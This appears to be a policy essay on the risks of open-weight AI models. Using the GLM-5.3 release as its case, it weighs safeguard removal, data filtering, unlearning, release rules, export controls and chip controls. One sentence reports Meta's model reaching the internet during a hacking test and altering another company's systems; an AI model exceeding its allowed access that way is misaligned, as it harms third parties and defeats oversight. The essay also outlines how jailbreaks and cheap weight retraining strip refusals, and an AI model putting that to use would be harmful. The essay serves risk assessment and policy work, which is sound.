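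Z.ai's experience is the best guide to how much blocking distillation would slow a rival. If filters kept exploit answers out of its training data, Z.ai needed about two months after GLM-5.2 to gain the missing ability through practice, or longer if it had started earlier. Blocking answers about one dangerous ability might therefore delay a developer that already has a strong general model by around two months. Stopping distillation altogether could cause a longer delay, since a rival would also have to build the general model without help, but there is no good basis for estimating how much longer.

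## Building safeguards into open-weight models

Security against theft and copying doesn't help when a developer publishes its model's weights. People who want the benefits of open models without the danger therefore hope for models that lack the dangerous ability, or in which the ability is too expensive for most attackers to restore.

Z.ai prepared GLM-5.3 for release much as it would have prepared a closed model. It added filters, trained refusals and a system to monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Attackers can leave out the filters and the monitoring, but these still protect careless users from accidents and save honest companies work when they build products on the model.

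A model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them after its weights are released, but this training doesn't remove what the model knows. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that late training of this kind rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" around them, which a little more training can undo. A company can even undo it by accident when adapting a model to its own documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

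### How GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 performed

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how openly malicious a request was. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but more often than the American ones.

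The safety non-profit SaferAI got a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. SaferAI's hacking results are consistent with CAISI's if its tasks also looked like ordinary security work. The biology results are harder to reconcile because CAISI recorded some refusals.

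CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so its results show only what an attacker can get by asking. Anthropic's researchers went further with GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains that the success rates of 64 to 100 percent reported by Fasano and colleagues cover three techniques, with 50 simulated attempts for each variant. The technique that worked 64 percent of the time relied only on what the tester told the model. The other two, which worked 92 and 100 percent of the time, require control over the model that users of a closed service don't have. Only the first technique therefore allows a direct comparison with Claude, which refused when the researchers tried it.

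Anthropic got the 100 percent result by altering the weights, using about $4,400 of computing time. It estimated that an experienced team would need only about $1,200. The original model refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused 2 to 12 percent and did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified copies online within days of the release, so most attackers wouldn't have to pay to alter the model themselves.

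Vonk points out that Anthropic profits from the conclusion that closed models are safer. It doesn't publish its own weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic ends its analysis by asking governments to test that model's successors. Anthropic also wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and didn't mention the two weeks Z.ai had spent on safety work before publishing. But anyone with the weights and some hardware can repeat the tests, and CAISI had already warned that users who run open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards.

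Closed models can be jailbroken too. According to The Next Web, testers at the non-profit FAR.AI found several hundred universal jailbreaks that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once, which Z.ai can't do for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

### Filtering the training data

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on versions without material related to biological threats.

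The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched each document for listed words, such as "pathogen", and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. This approved about 92 percent of documents with very little computation. A small AI classifier then checked the rest and selected which to remove, using less than 1 percent as much computation as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged.

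The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology closely related to threats. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent of these questions right, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which a model can't compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

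The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained resistant to learning it. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best safeguards that developers add after training.

That is a real improvement, but the attack was cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68 at the $2 per chip-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 is 46 times as large as the model attacked, so the same attack on a filtered model of that size would cost about $3,200 if the cost grew in proportion. The attack didn't fully restore the knowledge. Doing so would cost more, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. An attacker would also have to collect the right text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear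 how much of an obstacle that is.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology, but within biology the filter removed a good deal of harmless material. In the last stage of training, the strict version, which used only a word list, removed 9.4 percent of documents. The version that added a classifier removed 5.0 percent, so the classifier labeled almost half of what the word list had caught as harmless. Even a perfect filter would make the model less useful to people who work on vaccines, because they need some of the same virology as an attacker.

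The results of 2026 don't yet show that filtering works in the largest models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, but their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company released in August 2025. Its larger version has about 120 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

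Developers of specialised biology models already rely on data filtering. The makers of Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Black and colleagues later trained Evo 2 on some of those genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so this result doesn't show how much protection the filter gave.

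### Unlearning and resistance to retraining

Most developers already have a trained model and don't want to start again. They can instead try to remove knowledge from it, which is called unlearning. One leading method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing and harmless text doesn't. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, this worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody altered the model, and it reduced general ability only slightly. But it failed quickly when the model was retrained, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same Wikipedia training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

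Other researchers have tried to build in resistance to retraining. In a 2024 method called TAR, the developer repeatedly tries to restore the dangerous ability during training and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail. Two outside groups found that TAR still resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate.

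The inventors of such defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when outsiders test the same kinds of defences, the best hold for several hundred training steps. The results probably differ partly because inventors prepare a model for a narrow set of attacks and outsiders try others. A developer's test of its own defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

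O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false facts about biological threats. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents made them more familiar with the subject. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better than either method alone.

### Withholding specialised training

A developer can also choose not to train a model for the dangerous task. Axios reported that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking, and Z.ai could have left that practice out. One drawback is that defenders would have had a weaker tool for finding flaws. It is unclear how much weaker, because Z.ai called the model's hacking abilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which suggests that some came from general programming training.

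But somebody else can supply the missing training. Z.ai used further training to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in about two months. A criminal group probably couldn't match Z.ai's engineers, but another company might, and it could then publish the resulting model.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training it further. Its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on security contest problems to improve its hacking. The resulting model was still weaker in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. The test also suggested that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available from open models.

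This is a much better test than counting refusals because it measures what a skilled attacker could get from the model. Its main weakness is that OpenAI could use only the methods it had in 2025, while attackers can keep the weights and apply better methods later. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

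Developers could also publish only part of a model and keep the rest on their own servers. That would preserve some control, but it would be slow because the user's machine would have to contact the server for every word fragment. In small models, attackers can often reconstruct the hidden part. Encrypting the model so that it runs only with the developer's help is practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, but GLM-5.3 has thousands of times as many.

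### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best when an ability depends on specialist facts that most users never need, as in parts of virology. It works poorly for hacking, because finding flaws mostly requires reading code closely and working out what a program will do with unexpected input, and fixing bugs requires the same skill. A model would still learn that skill from ordinary code if its developer filtered out every hacking manual. Filtering out the code as well would make the model useless to programmers.

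A model can also make up for missing text by practising on exploits, which a computer can check in seconds, whereas checking a biological procedure usually takes a laboratory. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering works for hacking. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is a strong reason to doubt that it does, because any filtering would have happened before the training that produced the jump.

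Even in biology, the filter has to be broad. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole fields of science can produce durable safeguards, but that filtering out niche topics has not. A developer therefore can't rely on removing only the few most dangerous virology papers.

Supplying documents can also restore knowledge that a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. An attacker with a search tool or a folder of papers could do the same. Circuit breaking blocked this method, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined documents with retraining.

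O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the documents could read them without the model, so the model adds little. That seems only partly right, because a novice may need the model to explain a paper and apply it to a problem. But the novice has to find the right paper first, and a model that knows no virology may be bad at searching for it. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models. Filtering probably makes an open model less helpful to a novice, but nobody has measured by how much.

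### Checking a developer's claim

A developer that wants to publish a powerful model will usually claim that it is safe enough. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, technical staff rate full-access audits, in which testers can alter the model, as one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with filtering. An evaluator with that access can work through these questions:

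1. Did the testers switch off the outside filters and remove the refusals first? If they didn't, they measured safeguards that an attacker won't keep.
2. How hard did they try to restore the dangerous ability? The report should give the number of training steps, the data and the cost in dollars. Resistance to a $68 attack is worth knowing about, but it won't stop a criminal group with $10,000.
3. Did they try several kinds of attack, including harmless retraining? For hacking, they should also have let the model practise on tasks that a computer can check.
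4. Did they give the model relevant documents and a search tool, and combine these with retraining? This combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.
5. Did outsiders with no stake in the release repeat the attacks, and could they publish what they found?
6. Do the tests measure practical help with an attack, or only knowledge of facts?
7. What did the filter remove, and in which languages? The developer should also report how much harmless material it removed and how well the model now does in neighbouring subjects.
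8. What could an attacker already get elsewhere? If an equally capable open model exists, a new one adds little danger, but the evaluator should compare the versions without safeguards.
9. What will the developer do if the claim turns out to be wrong? It can stop offering downloads and publish a safer replacement, which slows the spread, but it can't recall the copies.

If the developer can't answer the first four questions, the evaluator should assume that attackers will get everything the model can do without its safeguards, plus whatever further training can add. For hacking, the evaluator should assume this even when the developer has filtered the training data carefully.

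## Setting rules for releasing model weights

If attackers can use every capability of an open-weight model, someone has to decide whether its developer should publish it at all. At present, developers mostly decide this themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard for when an advanced model is safe enough to publish, so one company can release a model that another would judge too dangerous. In the United States, the government's secret voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

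### From monitoring to prohibition

Governments have roughly seven kinds of rule to choose from, here from the mildest to the strictest:

| Rule | Legal lever | Who must comply | What a foreign developer can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Public funding, reporting duties | Domestic developers | Requests for information |
| Tests before release | Conditions for entering a market | Developers that want that market | The tests, if it gives up the market |
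| Fixed delay | A statute, or the developer's own promise | Domestic developers | The whole rule |
| Release in tiers | Official approval, licence terms | Developers and their users | Official approval |
| Duties on hosts and clouds | Domestic regulation | Hosting sites, cloud companies | The whole rule, if it uses a host at home |
| Liability | A statute or court judgments | Developers, companies that deploy the model | Judgments, if it has no property in the country |
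| Prohibition | A ban on publishing or using the model | Domestic developers, hosts and users | The ban on publishing |

Under monitoring, a government pays for staff and laboratories to test models as they appear, and intervenes only if it finds a serious risk. The American agency NTIA compared this with stricter options in 2024. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists time to build expertise as an advantage and cost to the government as a major drawback. A foreign developer can refuse to answer questions, but it can't stop anyone from testing weights it has published. However, the warning comes late. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The British and American institutes tested the model between those dates, which is about as fast as monitoring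 can be, but defenders still got at most eleven days' notice.

Compulsory tests before release would give more notice. The European Union comes closest to requiring them. Its AI Act covers both open and closed models, and Özcan and colleagues explain that the accompanying voluntary code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because the developer of an open model can hardly monitor misuse afterwards. MacCarthy wants the United States to require tests for both kinds of model. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which seems a poor reason to exempt it from tests that the old one needed.

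In a tiered release, a developer widens access to a model as evidence of its safety grows. It might offer the model through its own service first, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing serious has gone wrong. The middle stage depends on licences, which are weak safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence forbade military use, but people allegedly used its open models for Chinese military purposes anyway. Any researcher who has the weights can also leak them, as an employee of one of Mistral's customers did with a Mistral model.

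Rules for hosts could require Hugging Face to refuse a listed model, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop offering it to their cloud customers. These companies have offices and property in the United States, so the US government can enforce its laws against them even when it can't enforce them against the developer.

Liability leaves developers free to publish weights but makes them pay if somebody uses the model to cause great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer it to licences. Liability would probably need compulsory insurance, because a start-up can't pay a billion dollars in damages. Victims may also never learn which model the attacker used.

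In the United States, a prohibition might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Some people told NTIA that publishing weights deserves the protection that some courts have given to publishing source code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

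### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai combined a fixed delay with a simple form of tiers when it presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. It explained in the model card that it did so because hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during the last stage of training, above all in the later steps of building an exploit. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so only the growth in exploit-building went beyond its plans. eWeek reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

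During the delay, Z.ai kept the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Little is known about how it chose them. ChinaTechNews names two universities, Tsinghua and Nankai, and six security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, that helped Z.ai test the model. It does not say whether these were the vetted partners. A demonstration copy of the application form, Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, invites applications from organisations working in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology, but lists no criteria for choosing among them. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, but apparently did not say what test result would make it wait longer.

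Two weeks was too short for many repairs. If defenders were fixing 10 percent of their remaining exposed systems each month, the delay protected about another 3 percent of all systems. Fasano and colleagues later found that the extra refusal training did little against attackers who could alter the weights. The announcement may have been the most useful part, because any security team that read it on 14 August knew roughly when attackers would have the model.

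A delay tied to fixing software flaws would have been more useful. Z.ai and its collaborators had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Z.ai could have promised to withhold the weights until the makers had either fixed the most serious of these flaws or had 90 days to try.

The delay also did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, compared with the main model's 753 billion. Z.ai published its weights while the main model's were still due, under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. GLM-5.3 Flash may be much worse at hacking, but a rule that delays one model should also cover closely related models until somebody has tested them.

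The main model's licence is stricter, but not in a way that would hinder criminals. It allows people to modify the model and use it commercially, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Organisations need a security review only if they have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model to others as a service.

### Where export controls lose their hold

The American government used export controls to restrict two closed models in June, so officials considered using them on open-weight models too. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, argues that such controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

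In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded models whose weights were already "published" in the legal sense, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Export licensing normally lets officials decide whether a particular foreign buyer may have an item, but they can't control who gets a file that anyone can download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

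American export controls are even harder to apply to Chinese weights such as Z.ai's, which the company publishes from China. To keep Americans from using them, the U.S. government would need a power to restrict foreign technology within the United States, like the one it used in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software.

Controls can still act at several earlier points:

- A company that holds unpublished weights can refuse to send them abroad.
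- A company that runs a model as a service can cut off users. The June directive worked at this point. Mayer Brown (2026) traces its legal basis partly to a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Data centres can refuse computing power to a developer. Since 19 November, a data centre that uses advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China has needed a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
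- Suppliers can refuse to sell to a developer that the government has put on the Entity List.

The last two make it harder for a developer to build its next model, but they don't affect one it has already published. They also may not deter it from publishing. ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds* recounts that on 22 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights five days later, on the date it had planned.

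An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be porous and disrupt innovation, and recommends deciding how to release each model according to its risks instead. That approach seems right for models from countries that can enforce it. For Chinese models, American officials can only set rules for how American hosts and companies treat the weights after release.

### Taking a model down

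Nobody can take back the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded. By 6 September, nine days after its release, Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads and listed 37 compressed versions. Far fewer people probably have the model, since one person can download it many times, but there are still too many for anyone to trace them all.

Companies can still make the model harder to find and use. A hosting site can delete the model's page and block identical files by comparing their digital fingerprints. Compressed or altered copies have different fingerprints, so staff would have to find each one separately. Cloud companies can stop offering the model as a ready-made service, and search engines can drop links to it. Anyone who still wanted it would have to find a copy on a private site or a file-sharing network, check it for malware, and get it running.

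MacCarthy thinks this would make a banned model about as unattractive to ordinary users as anything else on the dark web. He compares it with laws against guns and child pornography, which reduce harm even though some people break them. The comparison with guns is not very convincing because, unlike model weights, a gun can be seized by police and can't be copied by its owner. More importantly, MacCarthy offers no measurements, and there seems to be no good public evidence of how much a takedown reduces misuse by unskilled people.

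Hardware requirements suggest that the effect of removing hosted copies depends on the size of the model. GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary laptop, so people without better hardware depend on companies that run it for customers, and would lose access if all those companies stopped. NTIA notes that people use models with well under 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. Many home computers can run models of that size, so removing the hosted copies would have much less effect.

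Also, people who lack skill may still have money. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had funding when it tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993, but it used the wrong strain of the bacterium, according to The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*. A sect like that could buy the hardware for GLM-5.3 and pay someone to set it up. A takedown would mostly stop curious or impulsive people, and it would work best in the first few days, before many copies exist.

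### The dispute over Chinese open models

American officials changed their position on open models within a year. In August 2025, Kratsios suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). By July 2026, he was accusing Moonshot of building Kimi K3 through large-scale distillation, and other officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese open models in response. A source close to the administration told Axios that the leading American AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

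Industry opposed broad limits in the July open letter that Nvidia published. MacCarthy credits a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, with helping to keep open models out of the government's review. OpenAI signed the letter, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3.

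There are good arguments against restricting the release of weights. Outside researchers need weights to examine how a model works and to improve its safety, and NTIA expects small businesses and universities to gain from models that they don't have to build themselves. ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, adds that the government accused Moonshot of fraudulent access and of using restricted chips, which are separate acts from publishing weights. Defenders against cyberattacks also gain privacy and speed by running models on their own machines. Uren reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 this way to analyse more than 17,000 of its attacker's recorded actions in hours instead of days.

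The evidence on poorer countries is mostly indirect. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues say GitHub partly attributes this to open AI tools, but few studies, they say, measure the economic effect of open-weight models. Sharma also warns that free weights can make a country dependent on the Chinese companies that sell related services.

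Restrictions on American models may push users towards foreign ones, such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released within days of the June directive. According to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, two days after the directive. People who wanted an alternative already had several, though the timing doesn't show that the directive led anyone to switch.

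The main argument for restriction is still that nobody can monitor or stop misuse of an open model. The Counterfactual emphasises biological weapons, where a single misuse could be catastrophic. Even so, it proposes applying most of its measures only if the government concludes, for instance after standard tests, that the risk from open models is unacceptable.

MacCarthy also opposes a general ban, which he calls "a terrible idea". In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, he proposes giving Chinese models the same mandatory safety tests as any others. He disagrees with the industry campaign about whether developers of open models should have the ordinary duty to find and reduce serious risks, and whether governments should ban a particular model that fails its tests.

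MacCarthy has the better case on the duty to test. A researcher or a hospital can benefit just as much from an open model if the developer first spends a few weeks testing it. Small developers would need help with the cost, or an exemption for models that are clearly weaker than those already public. He is less persuasive when he argues that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by distilling them. Distillation produces a separate and often weaker model, and the original developer can still close the accounts of those who do it.

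For foreign developers, he proposes making safety tests a condition of access to the American market, and using this as leverage in talks with China. That might work, because the Chinese government has worries of its own. Uren cites reports that it is considering limits on the export of new open models. President Xi Jinping praised openness in a July speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

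### A release decision

Suppose an American company has a new model that is very good at programming. The company removes the safeguards, gives the model some extra training, as an attacker might, and finds that it builds exploits better than any open model. The company then makes these estimates:

- 10,000 computer systems are exposed to this model but not to existing open ones.
- Each system that is still exposed on release day will cost society $20,000 on average.
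- Vetted defenders who have the model can fix 10 percent of the remaining systems each month.
- A rival will publish an equally capable model in five months.
- Each month of waiting costs honest users $10 million in lost benefits.

Publishing immediately would cause an expected loss of $200 million. Waiting five months would give defenders time to protect 41 percent of the systems, which would avoid $82 million of that loss. The company could also immediately publish an earlier version of the model, saved before it was trained to build exploits. With that version available, waiting for the full one would cost users perhaps $3 million a month, because most of them only want help with programming.

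| Choice | Loss avoided | Cost to users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full model now | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait two weeks | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Wait five months | $82 million | $50 million | $32 million |
| Publish the earlier version now, the full model in five months | $82 million | $15 million | $67 million |

The risk of publishing the earlier version is that another company could add the missing practice, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. If somebody published an equivalent of the full model after two months, the original company would avoid only $38 million of the loss at a cost of $6 million. That would still be a net benefit of $32 million, the same as waiting the full five months. So publishing the earlier version first is the best choice here unless somebody catches up even faster.

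Never publishing the full model would not reduce this loss any further, because attackers would have the rival's model after five months anyway. If no rival were close and the company had no earlier version to offer, it should wait seven months before publishing the full model, because an eighth month would cost users $10 million and avoid less than that in losses. If waiting cost users $25 million a month instead, the company should publish at once, because even the first month of waiting would avoid only $20 million in losses.

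The company also has to test both versions for biological risks. If either version helps novices with practical laboratory problems much more than existing open models do, the company should keep that version's weights private regardless of these figures, because five months is too short to build defences against a new pathogen.

If the biological results are reassuring, the company should publish the earlier version, give the full model to vetted defenders, and report the flaws it has found to the makers of the affected software. It should announce that it will publish the full weights in five months, or sooner if a rival releases an equally capable model. It should also state which test results would make it postpone or cancel the release.

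## Limiting access to computing power

In November 2026 the American government issued a rule that deleted the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster, and tightened control of the chips that train and run models. Chips are much easier to control than weights because nobody can copy a chip. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a few suppliers make the special memory they need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million of these AI chips in 2026, few enough for a government to register every one.

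Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the size of a site in Inner Mongolia from the cooling units visible in satellite images. They could tell that some buildings were in use because moving fans left coloured "ghosts" in one of the images.

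### Which uses of chips controls can reach

| Use | Chips needed | What controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands or more | Slow it |
| Running a dangerous model at scale | Hundreds or thousands | Slow it, if suppliers check their customers |
| Running one copy | One to eight | Almost nothing |

OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites forecasts that training could take millions of chips by 2030. A company has to get that many from a few large sellers or cloud providers, so a government can find it.

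Developers also need many chips to serve a model to large numbers of users. Moonshot ran short in July and stopped taking new subscriptions within days of announcing Kimi K3, according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. The shortage didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights a week later, because publishing takes hardly any chips. A shortage may even encourage a developer to publish, since other companies then supply the hardware to run the model.

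An attacker needs little computing power to run one copy of a model. The most compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, so it fits on a single Nvidia B300 chip, which has 288 gigabytes of memory, though such heavy compression probably makes the model somewhat worse. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an index that put the price of renting a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November. That is about $5,200 a month, so a criminal group with $10,000 could run the model for almost two months.

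### The rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May that sellers have also needed a licence since 2023 to supply Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

In January, however, BIS relaxed the rules for the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including enough supply for American buyers and third-party testing in the United States. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more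 AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Until November, Chinese companies could also rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Kimi K3 drew attention to the loophole, and by August BIS was reviewing how Chinese developers used it (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

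The licence rule of 19 November covers rentals of "significant" computing power that the supplier of the chips knows about. It applies to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS scores each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so a Chinese company can still rent about 750 H100s at one data centre without triggering the rule. Three H100s can just hold the compressed GLM-5.3, so 750 could run up to 250 copies. The rule therefore mainly restricts training and very large services.

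Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting an order. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the licence requirement for advanced chips now also covers shipments to Brazil and to four countries in South-East Asia (Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia), unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

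The rule has at least two weak points. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and a company could quietly use the same chips to train a language model. Chinese companies can also still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

Nanos and colleagues expect Congress to go further, and name two bills. The Remote Access Security Act would add control of remote access to the export-control statute, whereas the November rule covers rentals only indirectly, through the chips. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict chipmaking machines as the United States does. In early December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its new session begins in January 2027 will have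 to be reintroduced.

### What the controls have done so far

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

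China's main shortage is of chips, not data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, more than two fifths of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei's main problem is getting enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor.

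Even so, open-weight models, the best of them Chinese, were only 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, because matching an existing ability takes far fewer chips than developing it first. Horinger alone has the computing power of more than three H100s for every chip OpenAI used for GPT-4, and OpenAI's chips were probably weaker than H100s. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year even though the United States had far more chips. It said the chips would probably matter more for how much of the economy each country could transform.

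The short lag doesn't prove that chip controls fail to slow proliferation. The lag might have been shorter without them, and Chinese developers could legally rent the restricted chips throughout. The November rule is the first real attempt to stop this renting, and no one could see its effect on the lag before 2027.

Early signs suggest that it will slow some developers down. In the week of the announcement, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, though it may well keep some.

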